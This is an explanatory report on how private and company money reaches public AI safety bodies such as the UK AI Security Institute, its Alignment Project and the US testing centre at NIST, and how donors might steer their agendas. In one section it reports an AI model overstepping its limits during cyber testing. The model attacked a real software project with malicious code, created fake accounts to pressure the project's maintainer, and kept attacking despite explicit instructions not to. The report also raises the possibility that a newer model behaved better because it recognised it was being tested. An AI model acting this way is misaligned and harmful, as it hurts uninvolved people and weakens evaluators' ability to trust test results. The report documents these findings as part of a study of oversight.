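# Private money in public AI safety institutes and advisory bodies

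## How private money reaches public AI bodies

Since 2023 several governments and the United Nations have created bodies to study the risks of artificial intelligence, and older public institutions have taken on some of the same work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025, tests AI models, often before release, for risks such as helping an amateur break into a computer network or make a pathogen. The US government has its own testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Other bodies, such as the US National Science Foundation, fund research, and others give advice. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, Congress and federal agencies consult committees of the National Academies, and American defence officials have relied for decades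 on RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. This report uses "government-linked body" to mean any institute, panel or academy that a state or the UN created, chartered or relies on for testing or advice.

Public money pays for much of the work of public AI safety institutes and advisory bodies. Philanthropists and AI companies also contribute, and some of those companies make the models being tested. One worry is that a funder might get a result changed. Another, which is harder to investigate, is that a funder might influence which questions a body works on.

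Public AI bodies take private money partly because public pay scales cannot match what the companies offer. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, expected many of its 5,300 employees to become millionaires as they sold their shares. Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the British and American institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff", and gave this as a reason for philanthropy to step in. But philanthropy also competes with the institutes for staff. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and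 Biosecurity*, went to a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI.

Public budgets for AI research are also small compared with industry's. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024 industry was producing 90 percent of notable models. Public bodies therefore depend on developers for access to models, and more public money would not end that dependence, since only the developer can provide a model before its release. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this as a peculiarity of technology research as a whole, in which the industry that might face regulation also generates and controls the data that regulators would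 need.

### Eight routes

Private support reaches these bodies in several forms, which leave the funder with very different amounts of say.

| Route | What the funder provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core gift | Money the body may spend on any part of its mandate | A donor's untied contribution to the World Health Organization |
| Earmarked gift | Money for a purpose the donor has agreed | Coefficient Giving's support for RAND research on keeping AI models secure from theft |
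| Co-funded grant programme | Money that joins public money to support outside researchers | The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with philanthropic and company partners |
| Sponsored study | Money for an answer to one written question | A National Academies study of machine learning that one foundation paid for |
| In-kind contribution | Model access, computing credits or staff time | The early access to new models that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST's testing centre |
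| Privately paid staff | The salary of someone who works in a public office | A policy fellow in a federal agency who lives on a charity's stipend |
| Agency foundation | Gifts to a nonprofit that the law allows to raise private money for an agency | The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health |
| User fee | A compulsory charge on the companies under regulation | The fees drug makers pay towards the review of their drugs |

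A body that receives a core gift chooses its own work, though the donor can decline to renew the gift. Companies must pay user fees. A body can replace one donor's money with another's, but only Anthropic can give it access to an unreleased Claude model. A company that provides access but no money may therefore have more leverage than a foundation that gives millions.

Private money can also influence a public body without being paid to it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists several such grants, none of them to a government. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems for AI models, and supported LAB-Bench, a biology counterpart, and it says national AI safety institutes adopted its benchmarks. It supported Redwood Research, a nonprofit that pioneered methods for keeping an AI system safe even when the system tries to get round its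 safeguards, and AISI now does similar work. It also paid for BlueDot Impact, whose courses trained people now on the staff of AISI and the United Nations. Coefficient wrote the list to attract other donors, so it had a reason to overstate its influence, but public bodies do use the benchmarks and employ people who took the courses.

### Five decisions a funder might affect

Suppose a public institute tests whether a new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Someone chose that question over others, such as whether the model treats job applicants unfairly, and someone picked the people to run the test. Those people chose a method, such as a multiple-choice exam or a supervised laboratory trial, and the two can give different answers. The findings include a judgement of how much help counts as dangerous. Someone then decides whether and when to publish the report, and how much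 of it the company may ask the institute to black out.

A funder could influence any of the five, but some kinds of influence are easier to detect than others. If a funder distorts a finding, another team can repeat the test and get a different result. If it blocks publication, a draft still exists somewhere, and the author probably objects. Critics can challenge a method once it is published, and they can look up who the researchers are and where they used to work. Influence over which questions get asked is the hardest to detect, because an unasked question leaves no draft, data or aggrieved author, and every study that did appear may be sound.

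AI research may already show a skew of this kind. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that corporate safety research concentrates on model alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Even a careful check of every alignment paper might not reveal this gap. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) argues more generally that industry money can bias a scientific record through misaligned incentives alone, without fraud or interference. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) adds that the technology industry's incentives can affect which questions researchers think are worth pursuing.

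The choice of research questions is also hard to police because funders and critics share a standard for judging whether an answer is wrong, but not for judging an agenda. Someone who thinks that AI might kill millions of people will regard a heavy emphasis on virus tests as good sense, while someone who worries about hiring software will regard it as capture, even if both accept every published result.

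### Steering and selection

If a body takes a donor's money and its agenda matches the donor's interests, the donor may have influenced the agenda, or it may have chosen to fund a body that already agreed with it. The two cases look much the same from outside.

Steering here means a change in a body's agenda, staff, methods or publications that would not have happened without the funder. It doesn't require pressure. For example, suppose an institute ranks ten projects and has a budget for the first four. If a donor pays for the seventh, which the staff already like, that project goes ahead while the fifth still waits. This is steering too, though mild and friendly. If the donor instead pays for the first project, which was going ahead anyway, the effect depends on what the institute does with the money it saves.

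An industry can shift a whole field by choosing which scientists to fund, even if no scientist changes their mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner named this "industrial selection", and *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explains how it works. Scientists use different methods, some of which tend to give results that an industry likes, and the industry funds the scientists who already use those methods. In a hypothetical field, ten laboratories use a method that tends to give reassuring results and ten use one that tends to give alarming results. Each laboratory publishes two papers a year, so each side produces twenty. If a funder gives the first ten laboratories enough money to double their output, the split becomes forty to twenty. Two thirds of the papers are now reassuring, although every scientist has worked honestly and kept the same method. If the funder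 also passes only the favourable papers to policymakers, the two effects reinforce each other.

A donor who proves that it only ever backed people who agreed with it has not proved that its money made no difference, only that the difference arose across the field rather than inside the body. This matters a good deal for a public institute because it draws its staff, benchmarks and outside experts from the field.

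Comparing an institute's project lists, job advertisements and published tests from before and after a gift can help show whether the donor changed its agenda or selected it because their priorities already matched. If the institute had planned the work before it met the donor, selection is the better explanation. The comparison is difficult because many of these bodies are new and have little record from before the gift. AI also moves quickly enough to change any institute's agenda within a year, with or without a donor.

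Comparing funded bodies with unfunded ones addresses that second problem. If both groups turned to cybersecurity in the same year, the donor explains little of the change. But donors can also influence institutes indirectly. If an institute that took no money from Coefficient still runs its benchmarks and employs graduates of its courses, the comparison will understate Coefficient's effect.

Where available, documents such as emails, grant agreements and successive drafts of a study's terms are the best evidence. They can show who first proposed the question and whether the wording changed after the donor saw it. Freedom-of-information laws generally cover government departments but not private foundations, so the record tends to be one-sided. The most useful documents concern disagreements, because when the donor and the body want the same thing, their actions don't show which of them decided.

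### The funders and what they own

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that the foundation has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists Tuna, Moskovitz and a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital as the board's three members. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* puts the foundation's assets at $7.94 billion in 2024.

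Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving cites a $10 million grant that it approved twelve days after the first conversation, a speed few public agencies could match. This process also lets a handful of people decide which safety questions get money. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that concentration in 2025, when it asked other funders to "correct our blind spots".

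Moskovitz and Tuna have had ties to both of the leading American AI companies. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI in its early years and later fell out with its leaders. He then became one of Anthropic's first investors and was a nonvoting observer on its board. A New York Times article, quoted at length in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), reported that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The stake would be worth billions of dollars, and their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removes the personal gain, but the same shares could still one day pay for AI safety grants, and a public body that accepts Coefficient's money has no public record in which to check whether they do.

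Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer names Coefficient as its main funder.

This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, a stake that could bias someone's judgement whether or not it does. It is less clear which way the bias would run. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which a shareholder bent on profit would not ask for. But Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said publicly that Coefficient refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as Transformer reported. She may be right, but Coefficient's grantmakers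 may equally think that campaigning for a pause does not work. The problem of steering and selection arises here within the donor, and the refusal alone cannot settle it.

Other philanthropies have smaller or less visible stakes. Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Anthropic named Eric Schmidt among the investors in its first large funding round in 2021. Google is also a major shareholder, and together with Amazon it owns about 28 percent of Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It said it bought them in the hope that "mission-aligned investors" would help protect the company's safety work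 (Omidyar Network, 2024). It paid $1.5 million, while the Ford Foundation paid $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The three purchases together made up less than one percent of what FTX's estate was selling. Holdings this small don't give a funder of AI policy work control over a developer, but they do give it a reason to want that developer to succeed.

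The AI companies' own charitable arms are tied to the companies by design. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund that the company will wholly own. It has promised not to use those shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise alone would not rule out a gift to a public testing institute. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and about half of its employees take part in a company scheme that matches their donations.

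Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety, let alone public bodies. Some of it will go to global health and animal welfare. The total depends heavily on share prices. In March 2026, with Anthropic valued at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Pollard put it at $112 billion at the November listing price. Its value had tripled in eight months without any new promises, and it could fall as easily. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion to give, or $37 billion a year if they spent a tenth of it annually. Her yearly figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors spend faster.

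The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes from those numbers that if money for scrutinizing AI companies comes to depend on AI shares, a crash would cut the budget for that work just when the case for it was strongest. In a boom, the investigators would owe their growth to the success of the companies they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, and one of them, Redwood Research, depends on Coefficient's grants. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, call for sustained "non-industry funding" for independent monitoring of AI systems and suggest that philanthropy could start it now, but it is not clear that a philanthropy's money still counts as non-industry once its assets are mostly AI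 shares.

The dependence is still partial. Coefficient Giving's grants come mainly from a Facebook fortune, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the organisation, forecasts about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, roughly an eighth of what the Good Ventures Foundation held in 2024. But Coefficient also says it is expanding now partly so that organisations will be ready to absorb a possible wave of new donations, which means some of its current grants already rest on an expectation about what AI companies will be worth.

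## The UK AI Security Institute and its co-funded Alignment Project

AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both companies support the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI runs for outside researchers. Public money pays for the institute itself. Any leverage the companies have over AISI would come from their contributions to those grants or from their control over whether AISI gets access to a model before its public release.

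### A directorate without legal powers

UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that also promotes the British AI industry. The institute is not a regulator, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that no legislation created it. Ministers set it up themselves in November 2023, so they can rename it, change its scope or close it without a vote in Parliament. They also choose its leaders. The government appointed Jade Leung Vice-Chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce at the same time (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

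Companies have no legal duty to cooperate with AISI. Rost notes that it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, demand changes to it or stop its release. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark promised none and said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra also pointed to existing regulators that October, when a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament). A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make testing compulsory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026.

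The government has been more willing to give AISI money than powers. In October 2026 it promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That increase is more than four times the whole Alignment Project fund and about 21 times OpenAI's gift to the fund. If every private donor left, AISI would have less to give to outside researchers, but it could keep testing unreleased models as long as developers provided them.

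### Access, and who can withdraw it

AISI often gets models early. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When AISI investigated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, in 2026, its researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and read the full chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Customers usually see only a summary of that text. An outside team needs the developer's help to switch off the filters or read the full text.

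The public knows little about the terms on which companies give this help. UK AISI has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but such memoranda normally state intentions and are not enforceable contracts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one arrangement in more detail. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a small number of researchers at each organisation read complete transcripts of the model's actions, while a larger group read versions with sensitive information removed. The two teams also discussed their findings as they went. The executive summary, which sets out these terms for access to the evidence, does not mention any terms for approving the text.

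A company can end such cooperation at any time. If it refuses to share a model, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public, according to Rost. This makes access a more plausible channel for hidden influence than grants. There is no sign that AISI has dropped a planned test because its staff feared that a developer would withhold its next model, but AISI's published work could look the same if it had. The American testing centre at NIST also relies on voluntary agreements.

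Rost rates AISI as "failing" on the ability to correct or halt the systems it examines. On accountability the rating is "adequate", largely because AISI publishes its results and its testing software. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements, but the facts behind the "failing" rating are hard to dispute.

AISI also recruits from the companies it examines. Its more than 100 technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. They may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. As ministry employees, AISI staff are covered by general British Civil Service rules, which require them to declare private interests that could conflict with their duties. The department mostly does not publish these declarations. The rules protect against a conflict when a manager recognises it and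 acts, but outsiders can check little. Even less is public about the interests of the Alignment Project's advisers, who are mostly academics and others from outside government.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the backers at both dates.

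| Kind of backer | At the launch | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and publicly supported research organisations | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies that develop AI or sell computing | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
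| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The announcements give a figure for only one private backer's contribution. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI's share as £5.6 million and mentions "additional support" from Microsoft and others. OpenAI therefore supplied about a fifth of the £27 million fund, and nearly half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. The announcements don't divide the other £21.4 million between taxpayers, companies and philanthropies, so the private share could be anywhere from a little over a fifth to most of the total. They also don't show whether the British government is the largest contributor.

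Cash is equally hard to separate from support in kind. The original call for applications, in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, offered successful researchers computing from Amazon. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing, and AISI later described the offer as cloud computing and API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. Anthropic may have given only credits, or both credits and cash. AISI and the ministry haven't said in these announcements whether the £27 million includes the value of the credits. This matters because a company sets the price of its own credits, and providing them may cost it much less than their face value. Unlike cash, credits for Claude can also be used only for experiments on Claude.

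The call also offered a third form of support, venture capital for researchers who wanted to turn their work into a business. Venture investors choose companies they expect to earn a return from, so this money should be counted separately from grants, even if the same project advertises both.

Co-funding of this kind had a precedent in the US, where the National Science Foundation had run AI grant programmes with private donors. The private money made the Alignment Project larger, but Britain did not need donors to fund alignment research at this scale. ARIA, a public agency and one of the project's backers, had announced its own £59 million programme the year before, as Transformer noted, so the government could probably have found another £15 million or £20 million for the Alignment Project.

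### From the call to the awards

AISI published the research agenda under its own name, months before OpenAI joined. It set two priority questions in the call: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both questions are open to many academic fields, but they rest on the assumption that companies will build very capable systems and that the task is to make them safe. A proposal to study whether companies should build such systems at all, or how hiring software treats applicants, would have been hard to fit under either question.

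Outsiders had some part in setting this direction. UK AISI told applicants that a team of expert advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Seven people were on it:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
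- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research

Several of the project's advisers have stakes in the field. Kolter was on OpenAI's board when the project opened, as Transformer reported, but AISI's website and the government's press release give only his university post. OpenAI was not yet a donor, so his appointment did not come with a donation. The company gave the project £5.6 million seven months later, when Kolter was already advising on its research focus. Shlegeris's organisation depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, which is not among the project's backers. Levine's employer makes models that AISI tests.

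Bengio's case is the most direct because it involves an award. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the first 60 grants. When AISI announced the grant, it named him as LawZero's founder but did not mention his advisory role or whether he had recused himself from any discussion of the application. He may well have done so. The advisers may also have had no part in choosing grantees, since AISI describes a separate process for that. AISI could settle the question by publishing a note on recusals.

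The selection had two stages. Researchers had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short expression of interest. UK AISI received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101 after assessing their relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. The timetable allowed one week for this assessment, though AISI may not have kept to it. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks refining its plan and budget with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, a moderation board considered them, and 60 from eight countries won funding.

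About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those won a grant. The first stage eliminated some 700 applications, using criteria that began with relevance to an agenda AISI had written. AISI's staff also helped the finalists improve their proposals before the reviewers saw them. AISI's alignment team was probably the strongest influence on the final list, because its members shaped the programme at more points than any donor visibly did.

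AISI did not name the reviewers or the members of the moderation board in its announcement, so the announcement does not show whether any of them worked for a backer. Despite the firewall between funders and grantees, the call also left funders some decisions about the largest projects and the commercial ones. Grants would typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, but the "coalition partners" might consider larger ones. Companies that applied would face additional terms based on the funding partners' requirements, and private investors would decide where to put venture capital. The government has not reported in these announcements whether any funder used this discretion.

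Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, is listed among the project's backers, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes it as supporting the administration of OpenAI's grant. This role, as described, includes no part in choosing projects. It is closer to handling payments than to protecting a public body by standing between the donor and the researchers.

### OpenAI's claim about its gift

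When OpenAI announced the gift, it wrote that its money would not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". It said the money would only increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support in the current round.

The dates mostly support this. AISI published its questions in July, closed applications in September, and planned to send out decisions by 19 November. OpenAI announced its gift the following February and said that expert reviewers had already assessed a large pool of proposals. It could have been talking to AISI for months by then, and the timetable may have slipped. But OpenAI would have had to take part very early to affect the questions, and by the time of the announcement little was left to decide except how many proposals to fund.

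If the whole £27 million went into 60 awards, the average was £450,000, and OpenAI's gift paid for about twelve of them. If the moderation board had ranked the finalists and had enough money for the first 48, the gift would have funded the next twelve without changing the order. The donor in the earlier example, by contrast, skipped the next project in the queue to pay for a favourite. The best way to check whether the gift changed the order would be to compare the board's ranking from before February with the final awards. AISI is part of a ministry, so anyone could at least request the ranking under freedom-of-information law.

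As a group, the three projects that AISI chose to describe do not look like what a company would fund for its own benefit. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. This design differs from the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which act on a user's behalf. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives that should surround AI systems once companies deploy them. The third project is closer to the companies' commercial interests. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they will also examine whether changing a core part of today's language models can speed up training and improve performance. AISI picked these three of the sixty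 winners to show the programme's range, so they are not a representative sample. It also published the full list of winners, but it gave only the number of unsuccessful finalists, 41, and not their topics.

The agenda fits OpenAI's interests in a different way. The company argued that frontier laboratories are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and large amounts of computing power, and that outsiders should explore theoretical and conceptual ideas. The awards span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, which is close to what OpenAI wanted from outsiders. This division of labour makes sense for academics, who rarely have access to unreleased models, but it leaves the most revealing experiments to the companies. The Alignment Project already suited OpenAI, so the company more likely funded it for that reason than to steer its research.

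OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences were backers from the start and could have commented on the questions before AISI published them. There is no public record of whether they did. A second round would have been a better test, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been in the coalition while AISI wrote the call. In February 2026 the government expected to open a second round that summer. By August UK AISI had closed applications and thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to make other academic grants.

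### A critical report on a donor's model

In late July 2026, while testing the hacking abilities of several models, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's access to the real internet on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reported that AISI disclosed the incident within days and named models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were by then backing the Alignment Project.

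In a further AISI study in October, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. When the record of a task grows too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

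After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run, even after sixteen edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. It also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional more often than any other model in the comparison did. One was that the maintainer's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such instructions too.

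Järviniemi and colleagues criticised more than one company's models. Six of the seven models in this experiment, two of them from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they would say, if asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The researchers left OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part because it too often recognised that the scenario was simulated. They explained the omission openly and included the model in a second evaluation, of 100 simulated scenarios, which makes it less likely that they left it out as a favour to another donor.

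The passage that best shows AISI's independence from Anthropic concerns the company's newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack at all. Anthropic would like to credit better training. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that part of the improvement might have come from the model's growing awareness that its alignment was being tested, so it might behave worse outside tests. The two organisations disagreed about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Criticism of an old model does a company less harm if it can say that the new one has fixed the problem, and AISI cast doubt on that reassurance a few weeks before Anthropic listed its shares.

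This is good evidence that AISI will publish findings a donor dislikes, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, AISI had its own reputation to repair, and blaming the model would shift blame away from the testers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues did acknowledge that AISI needed safer testing environments whatever the model's faults, and they have given the transcripts to METR, an independent testing organisation, for a separate review. Second, AISI had little chance of keeping an attack on a stranger quiet, whereas it could much more easily withhold a disappointing result from an ordinary test.

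Anthropic cooperated throughout and published its own analysis on the same day, so the episode does not show what AISI would do if a company objected. The report is evidence about two of the five decisions set out earlier, the findings and their publication. It has little bearing on how AISI normally chooses what to test, because an accident led AISI to this subject.

The British government stayed on good terms with the company after the incident. On 24 October, the day after AISI's report appeared, it announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share is credits and model access, not cash. The lab is separate from AISI, and its job is to detect and counter biological threats, not to evaluate its donors' products.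 Even so, the announcement suggests that the government kept Anthropic's goodwill despite a harsh report from AISI. It also means that the government now has more to lose if a later report damages that goodwill.

### Who narrowed the remit

The clearest change in AISI's agenda came with its new name in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security. The new agenda concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and left out bias, discrimination and broader harms to society. Critics included the technology publication The Register, and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted its mocking response. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, denied that much had changed, telling Security Matters that the institute's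 focus "from the start has been on security".

Ministers' priorities better explain the narrowing. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced it and gave security and economic growth as the reasons. In the announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government presented the new institute as a way to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use. It had published a plan for growth through AI weeks earlier. In the same month as the announcement, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit, which suggests a wider shift in policy. The Alignment Project opened five months after the announcement and OpenAI's gift came a year after it, so neither can have caused the change.

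The companies may have had influence in other ways. They had been giving AISI access since before the renaming, they talk to ministers, and a government that wants AI investment has reason to keep them happy without being asked. But the narrower remit did not obviously benefit them. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons can produce findings that delay a release or force a company to add expensive safeguards. A developer choosing AISI's agenda might well have preferred the bias tests.

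The ministers' choice also shaped the grants. AISI framed both of the Alignment Project's priority questions around risks to collective security, the language of its new remit, and donors then paid for research on those terms. The narrower remit also changed what AISI needs from developers. AISI needs a developer's consent to test what an unreleased model can do to a computer network with its safeguards off, whereas anyone with a customer account can test whether a released model treats job applicants unfairly.

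## The US testing centre at NIST and the plan for a NIST foundation

Congress funds the US testing centre, which is part of NIST. Britain's AISI runs a grant fund with companies whose models it tests, but the US centre has no such fund. It still depends on the same companies for models to test, and some members of Congress want to create a nonprofit that would raise private money for NIST as a whole.

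### Three names and a mandate

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced "Super Intelligence" as the administration's term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen 2024), which NASA updated that November, explains that the agency is rewording its own material to match. A House bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

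NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also examine foreign models for back doors and hidden influence. In November 2026 the centre sought public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

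The centre must also represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The officials who test American companies' models are therefore supposed to help protect those companies from foreign rules, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the industry even if no company offers them a gift.

### A $10 million budget

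Congress has given the centre little money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the lawmakers' instructions for the 2026 financial year, which reserve at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for the centre. President Trump signed the appropriations act on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The full $10 million would be about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. The British government promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, more than ten times as much, though the two sums may cover different periods.

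Congress had not settled NIST's 2027 funding by late November. The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators published their draft only on 12 November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

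A separate House bill would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though appropriators would still have to vote to provide the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had asked House appropriators for more money in a letter that AI safety nonprofits, universities and software companies also signed.

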